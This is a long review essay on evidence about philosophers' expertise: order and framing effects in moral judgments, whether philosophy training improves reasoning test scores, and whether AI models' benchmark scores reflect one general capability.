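The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance, but the table contains no evidence that philosophers resist the effect. They did no better on the other two pairs.

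Participants also gave their opinion of the doctrine of double effect, which says that using someone's death as a means to a good end is worse than causing a death as a side effect. Many philosophers use it to explain why the push is worse than the switch. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who read the switch case first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read the pushing case first. When the order of the moral luck cases worked in the same direction, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. Among ethicists with doctorates it was 62% against 29%. Other people's answers showed no such pattern, perhaps because they did not notice that the doctrine was relevant to the cases. Noticing this is a philosophical skill that the philosophers apparently had, but they may have used the doctrine to justify verdicts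 that the order had influenced.

A larger study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave philosophers a better chance to show expertise. It recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long on the first case as the other participants did (a median of 98 seconds instead of 49), but the order of the cases influenced their answers just as much. The sample was big enough to detect even a small difference between philosophers and others, but the study found no clear difference.

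Knowing the trolley problem, claiming expertise on it, or having had a stable opinion about it beforehand also did not reduce the effect of the order in which the cases appeared. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts equally when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second. For the remaining philosophers the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance.

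Philosophers' greater reflectiveness therefore seems to be of little use here. Someone who checks her answer to the widget problem can discover that 100 minutes is wrong, but she has no way to check whether she would have judged the switch differently if she had read about it first.

The effect on the doctrine of double effect did not reappear in the larger study, in which 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after one order and 62% after the other. But half of the participants had read about dropping a person through a trapdoor instead of pushing him, and this seems to have influenced philosophers' views on a different principle. Of those who had read about the trapdoor, 32% said that harming someone face to face is better than harming someone impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. So there is some evidence that cases influence the principles philosophers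 accept, but it is unclear which principles they influence and when.

### The wording of the cases

The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a nuclear meltdown threatens to kill 600 people. Some participants read that a safe plan will save 200 of them, while others read that 400 will die under that plan, which is the same outcome. The risky plan has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Among philosophers, 32% chose the risky plan when the description was about lives saved and 79% when it was about deaths, compared with 43% and 83% of other people. Philosophers who already knew about such effects of wording, which psychologists call framing effects, were no less prone to them.

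These choices may not be mistakes. The psychologist David Mandel suggested people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, which would make the safe plan more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have mattered just as much in the second disaster people read about, when their choices were closer to an even split. They also think experts would probably know that the numbers are exact.

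In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested moral philosophers and lay people for five biases, including this one. In their shark case, Carl can save five swimmers by making a noise that diverts a shark, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Everyone rated the claim that Carl should make the noise. Some people's version ended by mentioning that this would save the swimmers, and other people's that it would kill the fisherman. The remaining cases tested how people group gains and losses, whether they judge themselves as they judge others, and whether an extra option changes their view of the existing ones.

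On average over the five cases, the wording influenced both groups. Lay people shifted more, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Individually, only the disaster case showed a significant effect on philosophers, while both the disaster case and the shark case did for lay people. A more lenient test found effects in three cases for philosophers and four for lay people.

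The philosophers' clearest advantage in this experiment was their resistance to the wording of the shark case, but the evidence for it is weak. An effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even if the groups hardly differ. In the comments on the post, Wiegmann accepted that the shark result would not be significant after correction for the number of tests, though he would bet that it would replicate. It is also unclear what the philosophers did better. A reader suggested that the word "killed" makes people think of an intention to kill. Horvath answered that nothing in the story implies such an intention, so lay people who thought this had misread it. If he is right, the philosophers' advantage would be in reading the story accurately, which could help them with stories about any topic.

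This experiment also cast doubt on an earlier result. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) had found that 36% of philosophers endorsed flipping the switch when they imagined themselves at the controls, but only 9% when they imagined someone else there. Lay people had shown the opposite tendency. Horvath and Wiegmann found no significant effect in either group and think it probably doesn't exist. Similar caution is warranted about an experiment in which the smell of a cleaning product influenced the judgments of philosophers and lay people in opposite directions.

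### Possibility and language

All of these failures concern ethics, so they could reflect something peculiar to moral judgment. Hendy and Kilov (2022), in *Pundits and Possibilities*, tested a skill that philosophers need in almost every subfield, the ability to tell what is possible. They used modal illusions, which are problems about possibility with a tempting wrong answer. For example, suppose that exactly one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

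- There is a king or an ace in the hand, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace in the hand, or both.
- There is a jack or a ten in the hand, or both.

There can't be an ace in the hand, because an ace would make both statements true, and only one of them is true. When asked whether there could be an ace, many people say yes because it would make the first statement true.

Among 395 participants, training in mathematics predicted success with such illusions, but training in philosophy did not. This is the most direct evidence here against a general capacity, because the problems have verifiable answers and require no knowledge of any philosophical topic. Mathematicians may, however, have been good at them before they studied mathematics. The result also doesn't show that philosophers are bad at the questions about possibility they usually argue over, which have no verified answers, such as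 whether a creature physically identical to a human being could lack consciousness.

The other test outside ethics was about language. Some words have one dominant meaning and a less common one. "See" usually refers to vision, but it can also mean being aware of something, such as a problem. In an example from the comments on Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, Jack "sees the problems behind him". This makes sense if Jack knows about the problems, but it may sound odd to a reader who still assumes that people see what is in front of them. The tendency to draw such inferences from the dominant meaning is called linguistic salience bias. It could easily distort judgments about thought experiments, because philosophers often use familiar words in unusual senses.

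Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot (2022), in *Philosophers’ linguistic expertise*, asked academic philosophers and psychology undergraduates to rate how plausible various sentences were. The philosophers were better at suppressing inferences that did not fit the context, but they were about as susceptible to linguistic salience bias as the students, and at similar points. This is surprising, because suppressing irrelevant inferences should protect against the bias, and the philosophers were presumably more experienced readers. If a skill doesn't help with such a closely related problem, there is less reason to expect it to help in distant subfields.

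### Where philosophers do better

Guido Löhr (2019) tested philosophers and lay people on different versions of the Experience Machine. The philosophers gave more consistent answers but still showed a status quo bias, a preference for whatever one already has. Someone with this bias might refuse to enter the machine and also refuse to leave it if she learned she had been inside all along. Philosophers can therefore have an advantage and a weakness on the same thought experiment, which is hard to explain if a single skill covers a whole subfield. However, many philosophers have discussed the machine before, so they may have been more consistent because they remembered their earlier answers.

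Samuel Schindler and Pierre Saint-Germier (2022) provide the best evidence for a skill that extends across subfields. They tested how well people could identify the information that matters for the verdict on a thought experiment. Their stories resembled the Gettier case, Fake Barns, Twin Earth and two cases about the mind. In the Chinese room, a man follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding them, and in the other case, Mary knows all the science of colour but has never seen any. People with doctorates in philosophy did better than lay people, though the effect was small.

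The method model predicts this result, and picking out relevant details is closer to philosophers' daily work than giving a verdict. But philosophers could have recognised the stories. Someone who has taught Fake Barns knows that the nearby fakes matter, whether or not she could have worked it out herself. An average over several stories may also hide large differences between the stories.

### Specialists' verdicts

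If the subfield model is right, specialists should judge cases in their own field differently from everyone else. Edouard Machery (2012) tested this with the Gödel/Schmidt case about names, in which Gödel takes credit for a proof he stole from Schmidt. Most people think that "Gödel" refers to the man who stole the proof. Philosophers of language and semanticists, who study meaning, gave this answer more often than comparably educated lay people. Linguists who specialised in discourse, the history of languages or language in society were more inclined to think that the name refers to whoever discovered the proof.

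If studying language simply made people better at judging what names refer to, the judgments of both groups of specialists should have shifted in the same direction. The two groups may have learned different theories in training, or people may have chosen specialisms that suited the views they already had. The result is evidence that judgments vary with specialism, but not that specialists are more often right.

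Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman (2020) compared philosophers' judgments about knowledge with those of lay people and other academics. Philosophers were less willing than either group to say that the protagonist knows something in some cases like Gettier's. But academics in other fields were more sceptical overall, and stories that raised doubts about what someone knows influenced philosophers least. Philosophical training, or whatever else distinguishes philosophers, therefore seems to go with strictness about beliefs that are true by luck, rather than with general caution. This would fit both the restricted model and the Warsaw researchers' explanation that philosophers adopt the accepted verdicts on particular kinds of case.

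### Rini's objection

Rini thinks the early experiments on philosophers show much less than they seem to, because only the philosophers knew the standard cases. An ethicist who has taught the trolley problem for years can remember what she thinks, so the order of the cases should not affect her answer, even if philosophical training does not improve judgment. But the order did affect some philosophers' answers, which needs explaining.

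Rini considers four explanations. Some participants may not have been real experts, or may have answered too quickly to notice that they knew the cases. Others may never have formed an opinion and answered only because the questionnaire required it. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, only 47.9% of the philosophers in the main group plainly accepted either diverting the trolley or leaving it alone. None of these three would discredit the careful judgments that philosophers use in their theories. The fourth explanation is that some philosophers' opinions change from one occasion to the next. This would be a serious problem only if they did not realise it, since a philosopher who knows that she wavers on a case can avoid relying on her verdict about it.

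Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger study answers part of this objection. It found order effects even among philosophers who knew the cases, claimed expertise and said their opinions had been stable, and even when they had to stop and think. If these philosophers described themselves accurately, some philosophers waver without knowing it. But people may be reluctant to admit that their opinion on a topic they teach is unstable, so some who reported stable opinions may have known otherwise.

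Rini would prefer to question the same philosophers on two occasions, ask how confident they are, and let them answer that they have no settled view. Unfamiliar cases would also help, but philosophers are likely to recognise a trolley problem even if the trolley is replaced with something else. The card puzzles and the sentences about seeing are less open to the objection, because few philosophers will have a considered opinion on whether Jack can see the problems behind him.

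*Discerning What Matters* (2025) compared people and AI models on 12 new moral scenarios. The researchers recruited 12 specialists in moral philosophy to respond to the scenarios, then selected the best response to each. The selected responses came from nine of the 12 specialists. This is a sensible way to find out how good a philosopher's answer can be, but it can't show how well a typical philosopher does, or whether a philosopher who does well on one scenario also does well on others.

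### Testing one skill at a time

These mixed results support Egler and Ross's proposal to investigate particular skills one by one. They oppose accepting or rejecting the expertise defence as a whole, and think existing experiments already support it in one case. Horvath and Wiegmann also see room for a piecemeal defence, but they point out that philosophers cannot tell which biases they resist without empirical evidence. An ethicist who learns that she is probably immune to the wording of the shark case still doesn't know whether she is immune to such effects in other cases.

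Failing one of these tests also doesn't prove that someone lacks expertise. In *Intuition Fail*, Buckwalter (2014) proposes that philosophers' errors may resemble the known failures of experts in other fields. The chess players who missed a better solution because they knew a familiar trick were still experts.

Philosophers as a group resist some biases but not others, which is evidence against a general method that protects them from every irrelevant factor. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether some philosophers are better than others on all kinds of problems. Suppose the order of cases sways 30% of philosophers and the wording of a question also sways 30%. If the same people are susceptible to both, 70% of philosophers are immune to both, and a general capacity might explain why. If the two weaknesses are independent, only 49% are immune to both (0.7 × 0.7), and 9% are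 susceptible to both. The group averages would be the same in either case.

Several experimenters gave the same philosophers more than one task. Horvath and Wiegmann's participants all read five cases, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman's read both boxcar and disaster cases. But each person saw only one wording of the shark case or one order of the boxcar cases, so we can't tell how that person would have responded to the other wording or order. The tasks were also all about ethics. To find out whether the same philosophers do well on all kinds of philosophical problems, researchers would have to give each person both versions of many cases from several subfields, with enough time between versions to forget the first answers.

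## Whether studying philosophy improves reasoning on other tasks

Philosophy departments often advertise their students' high scores on admission tests for graduate and law schools. If philosophy trains a general ability to reason, its students should score well even though the tests use passages on topics that philosophy courses don't cover. But the philosopher Neven Sesardić objected, in an essay quoted in Quillette's *On the Benefits of Philosophical Instruction*, that philosophy students may be brighter than average to begin with. Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez could not rule this out when they reviewed the research in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, but they had much better data a year later.

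### Half a million American students

*Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025) uses surveys of 649,511 students, 4,843 of them philosophy majors, at 804 US colleges and universities. The students answered one survey at the start of their first year and another at the end of their last. They reported their scores on the SAT, a test that many US universities use for admission, in the first survey. Those who graduated between 1994 and 2004 later reported their scores on the GRE, which graduate schools use, and the LSAT, a law school test that consists mostly of logical reasoning. From 2010, the surveys instead included two questionnaires. On the Habits of Mind scale, students report behaviour that suggests curiosity and intellectual rigour. The Pluralistic Orientation scale in effect measures open-mindedness.

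Sesardić was partly right. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal part of the SAT had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy, while scores on the math part made no clear difference. On the first-year questionnaires, students who scored one standard deviation higher on Habits of Mind had 34% greater odds of majoring in philosophy, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on Pluralistic Orientation had 13% greater odds.

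To remove this head start, Prinzing and Vazquez in effect compared students who had started at the same level. They estimated how GRE scores rise with SAT scores, predicted each student's GRE score from their SAT score, and checked whether philosophy majors beat their predictions by more than other students did. This also accounts for many unmeasured influences, such as a good school or well-educated parents, as long as they had already affected the SAT scores. For the questionnaires, they used students' first-year answers in the same way.

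| Measure at the end of university | Philosophy majors | Other majors | Gap in standard deviations | Rank of philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | 573 | 540 | 0.48 | 1st of 57 majors |
| LSAT | 157 | 155 | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative | | | No significant gap | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of Mind | | | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Pluralistic Orientation | | | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

The 33-point gap on the GRE Verbal equals 0.48 standard deviations only if one standard deviation is about 69 points. This is apparently the standard deviation among students with similar SAT scores, so the gap would be fewer standard deviations if measured against all GRE scores.

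The lack of a gap on the GRE Quantitative suggests that studying philosophy does not raise the general factor in intelligence, since raising it should improve scores on every test that depends on it, including mathematical ones. Philosophy majors seem instead to improve at understanding and reasoning about what they read. However, many other students practise mathematics throughout their degrees, which could hide a small general benefit of philosophy.

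### What the adjustment could miss

Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge that the SAT has no section on logical reasoning, so adjusting for SAT scores may not remove all of philosophy majors' head start on the LSAT. Suppose future philosophy majors arrive 0.6 standard deviations ahead of other students in logical reasoning but only 0.4 ahead on the SAT, and that the two correlate at 0.6 among students with the same major. Adjusting for SAT scores would then remove only 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 of the lead in logical reasoning. The remaining 0.36 would look like an effect of studying philosophy, even if the courses had not improved anyone's reasoning. These numbers are invented, but philosophy students' high reflection scores in their first week suggest that such a lead is possible. This problem is smaller for the GRE Verbal result because the SAT does have a verbal section.

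Only some students take the GRE or LSAT, which could also distort the comparison. If only the best philosophy majors took the tests, but average students in other majors also took them, philosophy would seem to improve reasoning more than it does. Prinzing and Vazquez found no sign of this. Students with high SAT scores were more likely to take the tests, but no more so in philosophy than in other majors. But SAT scores don't measure motivation. Philosophy majors were about three and a half times as likely as others to take the LSAT, so more of them may have been determined to go to law school and studied hard for the test.

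The students also reported their own scores. Chris Surprenant, a philosopher who has surveyed many students, says in the comments on Daily Nous' *How to Show that Studying Philosophy Improves Thinking Skills* that students lie about their grades. He adds that this would bias the comparison only if philosophy majors exaggerate more than other students, and he sees no reason to think they do.

A second statistical method, which also took account of family income, parents' education, religion and political views, gave very similar results. Prinzing and Vazquez also cite Farieta and Delprato (2024), which matched similar trainee teachers in Colombia and found that studying philosophy improved their ability to reconstruct and evaluate arguments in texts. Studying philosophy therefore seems likely to have some effect, though its size is uncertain.

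An experiment would be more convincing. David Wallace, another philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, suggests offering a bonus of perhaps $1,000 for registering for a philosophy course, so that at least twice as many students apply as can take it, and then filling the places by lottery. To test the effect of a whole degree, he would pay likely philosophy majors roughly $50,000 each to accept a coin toss and, if it came up heads, to promise never to take another philosophy course.

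Prinzing and Vazquez leave open whether students who concentrate on ethics benefit differently from those in metaphysics. If both groups gained equally on the LSAT, they probably learned something that work in both subfields requires. If the gain came mostly from a logic course, the average for all philosophy majors would make philosophy as a whole look like better training than it is.

### Philosophy lessons in English primary schools

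The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods, has funded two large randomised trials in England of Philosophy for Children, a programme that the philosopher Matthew Lipman developed in the United States around 1970. Children hear a story or watch a film, then choose a question it raises and discuss it, while the teacher asks for reasons, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

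Gorard, Siddiqui and See (2015), in *Philosophy for Children*, assigned 22 schools to start the programme at once and 26 to wait. Most of the 22 schools held one session a week for about a year. Their pupils then made more progress on national tests than pupils in the waiting schools, by 0.12 standard deviations in reading, 0.10 in mathematics and 0.03 in writing. Among pupils eligible for free school meals, the advantages were 0.29, 0.20 and 0.17.

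However, the pupils in the philosophy schools did not overtake the others. In reading, they started 0.16 standard deviations behind and finished 0.04 behind. Gaps that arise by chance tend to shrink anyway. The trial's figures imply that pupils' earlier and later reading scores correlated at about 0.6, so a gap of 0.16 might have shrunk to about 0.10 without philosophy. That would leave an effect of about 0.06, half the reported one. Schools Week's *EEF defends philosophy report* says critics also objected that the researchers had not tested whether the results were statistically significant. The foundation replied that it had rated the findings only moderately secure.

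The children also took the Cognitive Abilities Test, which measures reasoning directly. The philosophy group gained 0.07 standard deviations more than the others. Gorard and colleagues attribute all of this difference to the verbal part of the test, where the effect was 0.08, but the effect on spatial reasoning was almost as large, at 0.07. An earlier study of 177 Scottish pupils had found an effect ten times as large (0.7) on this kind of test, although its lessons went on somewhat longer.

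In the second, much bigger trial, Lord, Dirie and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of philosophy for children*, compared 75 schools in the programme with 123 that were not. They found no evidence of an effect on reading or mathematics, either overall or for poorer pupils. Pupils in the programme were also no more likely to say that they were good at explaining their ideas or could work with people who had different opinions, although 96% of their teachers thought that pupils had become more respectful of others' opinions. But after two years, 35 of the 75 schools were not running the programme as planned, including six that had never started it, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Philosophy for Children*.

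A parent who commented on Daily Nous's *Philosophy for Kids Is not Math for Kids or Reading for Kids* (2021) wondered why anyone had expected philosophy to improve children's mathematics. Discussing whether it is ever right to lie has little in common with doing fractions, so any improvement in mathematics would be far transfer. Neither trial tested children on finding flaws in arguments, which is closer to what they had practised.

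Smaller studies have tested this more directly and found much better results. Wei and Chen (2025), in *The Effects of Philosophy for Children on Children’s Cognitive Development*, combined 33 studies and found an average effect of 0.59 standard deviations. The effects were 0.66 for critical thinking and 0.56 for reasoning, but small and not statistically significant for reading comprehension. One would expect this pattern if children mainly improve at what they practise.

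The averages are probably too high, however. Only four of the 33 studies were randomised, and smaller studies tended to find larger effects. The 33 do not include either English trial, although the two trials together had more pupils than all 33 studies combined. Several studies also used the New Jersey Test of Reasoning Skills. Gorard and colleagues note that this test was designed to measure the skills Lipman's curriculum teaches, so it favours children who have followed the curriculum.

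### Argument mapping

University students can practise analysing arguments more intensively by drawing maps of them. Each claim goes in its own box, with the conclusion at the top, and lines connect the conclusion to the reasons for and against it. For example, the conclusion might be that average happiness is a bad measure of how good a world is. One reason combines the claim that adding people in milder agony can raise the average with the claim that doing so does not make the world better. The map groups these two claims together because neither supports the conclusion without the other. Refuting either one defeats the whole reason, but not any separate reasons.

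Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, tested a 12-week course at Princeton in which first-year students mapped arguments from philosophical texts, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. Each week the students had a seminar of about three hours, spent another five and a half hours on exercises, and got detailed comments on their work. The 105 students in the seminar and 56 other students answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT before and after the course. The seminar students improved by 2.6 questions on average and the others by 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations.

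Cullen and colleagues could not assign students to the course at random, but they recruited much of the comparison group from students who had wanted to take it and could not get a place. The seminar students started with slightly lower scores, so they had more room to improve. Adjusting for this reduced their advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5. A marker who did not know which students had taken the seminar also gave their essays higher marks than essays by students in a philosophy lecture course. However, that comparison included only 15 seminar students, and both groups wrote about the same readings, so the better essays are not evidence of transfer to new subjects.

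The LSAT gain is good evidence that practice with philosophical arguments helps people analyse arguments on other subjects. It does not show that drawing maps is essential, because the students also had about 100 hours of practice with frequent feedback, and the comparison group had no similar course.

Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, who advocate argument mapping, estimate in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning* that intensive mapping courses produce an average gain of about 0.8 standard deviations, more than twice that of ordinary critical thinking courses. Much of the earlier research used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. Cullen and colleagues report that in recent studies in which students took both this test and LSAT questions, the effects on the LSAT questions were only a third as large. They consider the California test unreliable, partly because its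 two versions share some questions.

### Courses in logic and mathematics

Patricia Cheng and colleagues (1986) found that a term of introductory logic hardly improved students' performance on a well-known type of puzzle, even though the course had covered the rules they needed. In one version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Solvers must decide which cards they need to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but many people choose A and 4. If reasoning were a matter of applying formal rules, a course in logic should improve it on any subject, including these puzzles.

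Nina Attridge and Matthew Inglis (2013) followed English sixth-formers who were studying either mathematics or English literature, and tested them on inferences from statements such as "if the letter is G, the number is 7". After a year, studying mathematics had changed how students understood "if". The mathematics students were better at rejecting invalid inferences, such as concluding that the letter is G because the number is 7. But they were no better at accepting the valid inference that the letter is not G because the number is not 7.

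Different degrees may also improve different kinds of reasoning. Darrin Lehman and Richard Nisbett (1990) tested American students at the start and end of university. Social science students improved most at statistical reasoning about everyday events, and natural science and humanities students improved at reasoning with "if-then" statements. The students chose their own subjects, so other differences between them could have contributed to these results.

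Practice may explain the contrast between the logic course and the mapping course. Logic students usually work with symbols, and may not notice that the card puzzle requires a rule they know. Students who map arguments practise finding the structure of ordinary prose, which the LSAT also requires. Quintana and Schunn (2019) note that performance on the GRE, the LSAT and similar tests depends heavily on skill in argument. Philosophy majors who do well on these tests have practised the task for years, even if the topics are new to them.

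### The dispute over critical thinking

Education specialists have argued since the 1980s about whether teachers can teach critical thinking as a general skill. John McPeck, in *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981), argued that there is no general skill to teach, because thinking is always about something and fields differ in what counts as a good reason. The first premise is weak support, since writing is also always about something, and that doesn't rule out a general ability to write. The second is more serious, because the same kind of evidence can be decisive in one field and not in another. A counterexample refutes a claim about all triangles, but one patient who recovers without a drug does not refute the claim that the drug works.

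Robert Ennis, the best-known defender of general critical thinking, replied that some principles hold in many fields. For example, a conflict of interest makes a source less credible whether the topic is medicine or history. He accepted that people need knowledge of a subject to think well about it, and that they often fail to apply a principle in a new field unless they have practised it in several others.

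The psychologist Daniel Willingham largely sided with McPeck in *Critical Thinking: Why Is It So Hard to Teach?* (2007), for reasons that also apply to chess and surgery. He observed that teachers can tell students to look at an issue from several perspectives, but students who know little about the issue won't be able to think of any. Kilov's example of the control group illustrates the same point.

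Ennis distinguished four ways to teach critical thinking, and Philip Abrami and colleagues (2008) used his categories to compare the results of 117 studies. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but it varied with the approach:

- 0.09 when students studied a subject and had to pick up the principles of good thinking for themselves
- 0.38 for separate courses on the general principles
- 0.54 when teachers explained the principles as part of a subject
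- 0.94 when students had both a separate course and practice within a subject

van Gelder (2015), in *Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the type of instruction explains a substantial part of the variation in results. If there were no general skill, the separate courses should have had no effect, and if general principles were enough, adding a subject should not have helped. But different studies used different students and tests, so the ranking is only suggestive. In a larger review that Abrami and colleagues published in 2015, the average effect was 0.30, and the combined approach no longer stood out clearly.

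Philosophy teachers usually name the principles they use. A student who objects to a theory of knowledge learns that she has given a counterexample, and a teacher may ask which premise it refutes. This could help explain why philosophy majors improve more than students of other subjects that also involve a lot of reading and arguing. Such gains do not refute Willingham, though, because tests like the LSAT are designed to require no special knowledge, and someone who has become better at them may still be unable to judge a medical study.

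### Why test scores can rise while case judgments stay the same

A philosophy degree seems to improve students' scores on verbal and logical tests. The Warsaw students changed their verdicts mostly on cases their teachers had discussed. The tests and the cases measure different components of philosophical competence, so the two results are compatible.

A question like those on the LSAT might describe a town that makes helmets compulsory for cyclists. A year later, its hospital treats fewer cyclists for head injuries, and the mayor concludes that helmets prevent them. The student is asked what the mayor is assuming. One assumption is that the law did not cause people to cycle less. A student who has learned to look for unstated assumptions in papers on abortion can find this one too, because she needs only the passage and some common sense.

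Skill at finding assumptions does not tell her whether Mr Truetemp knows the temperature of his room. She can follow every detail of the story and still wonder whether a belief can count as knowledge if the person has no idea why it is reliable. To answer, she needs a view about what knowledge requires. The skill would help her examine an argument on that question, but she may never have come across one, and on the questionnaire she only had to give a verdict and her confidence in it.

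The two studies also differed in how small an effect they could detect. A test with many questions on different topics can detect a small improvement that affects all of them, but a change of the same size on a single case is easy to miss, especially with a few hundred students instead of several hundred thousand.

Neither study measured both components in the same people. Researchers could test philosophy students at the start and end of their degrees, using logical reasoning questions and cases their courses don't cover. If both components depend on one general skill, the students who improve most on the reasoning questions should also become less sensitive to the wording and order of the cases. If the components are separate, students' improvement on the reasoning questions should not predict much about how they judge the cases.

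## Whether AI models' abilities rise together, philosophy included

Getting hundreds of people to sit forty different tests is hard, but researchers routinely do something close to this with AI models. They run new models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and collect the results in tables that cover dozens of models and dozens of tests, though few of the tests are about philosophy.

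AI models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the same models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They gave each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*:

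score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and scores rise faster with capability when the slope is steeper. The estimated capability is 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.77 for the older GPT-4o, so on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-5 would score 88% and GPT-4o 33%. For real benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues assumed a single capability for simplicity. One number therefore summarises a model's scores well, but models could still have many separate abilities.

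### How much one dimension captures

Other researchers use the data to determine how many dimensions they need. They find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first dimension accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied a related method to 156 models and ten benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of benchmarks, and the figure was only about half, which is within the usual range for human intelligence tests. The number of factors also varies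 between studies. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues, which found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), with one by Ilić, which found a single factor.

The second dimension in Epoch AI's data separates models that are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the agentic end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the dimension "Claudiness". The dimension is small and only borderline significant. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their formula's prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that requires interpreting images.

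The general dimension may have weakened as developers began training models to reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released since September 2024. However, the second figure comes from only four models, which can differ along at most three dimensions, so the largest dimension must account for at least a third of the variance whatever their scores.

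The result also depends on which tests researchers include. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a standard human intelligence test in which they had to find the missing piece of a visual pattern. Their scores were almost unrelated to their average on ordinary benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09). With so few models this figure is very uncertain, but it is a reason not to assume that philosophy must follow the general trend.

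### Shared size, data and effort

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in both worlds, so, as with Thomson's dice, the correlations cannot show which explanation is right.

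AI models are also a more unusual sample than Spearman's schoolboys, because developers build each one to beat its predecessors. Suppose that half of the models are old and average 30 points on each of two tests, while the other half are new and average 70, with a standard deviation of 10 within each generation. Even if scores on the two tests are uncorrelated within each generation, they will correlate at 0.8 across all the models. With five such tests, the first dimension would account for 84% of the variance, close to Krakauer's 90%, though all of the correlation comes from the difference between generations. Epoch AI warns about this effect. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, which would rank in a similar order on almost any test.

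Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping internet text, and that companies train them with known benchmarks in mind. If a company adds more mathematics and more philosophy to its training data, its next model may improve at both, even if neither subject helps with the other.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found an average correlation of 0.64 between scores on 19 language and reasoning tasks, which fell to 0.48 after controlling for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). The remaining correlation could reflect differences in the amount and quality of training data. Kearns also thinks that the dominant factor in analyses of such scores is mostly a proxy for size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In a statistical model that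 included size and adjusted for the way scores flatten near their minimum and maximum, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But the figures were almost identical (41% and 37%) when Kearns kept the adjustment and left size out, so the adjustment, rather than the control for size, seems to have split the dominant factor.

Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and the Claude models in the data did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. If progress in coding carries over imperfectly to another technical subject, philosophy may also need its own investment.

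### Knowing philosophy and judging arguments

Recalling the philosophical literature, analysing a given argument and producing a new argument worth reading are different abilities, and most tests measure only one of them. For example, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces a philosophy question from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions. The model must give the year in which Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". This tests recall, so a search engine might pass where an excellent philosopher could easily fail.

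*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses one task to test whether a model understands theories about the nature and sources of law, and another to test whether it can apply them in legal reasoning. The separation is useful because two judges can reach different decisions from the same statutes if they hold different theories of law, and a model might describe both theories correctly without seeing how they affect a case.

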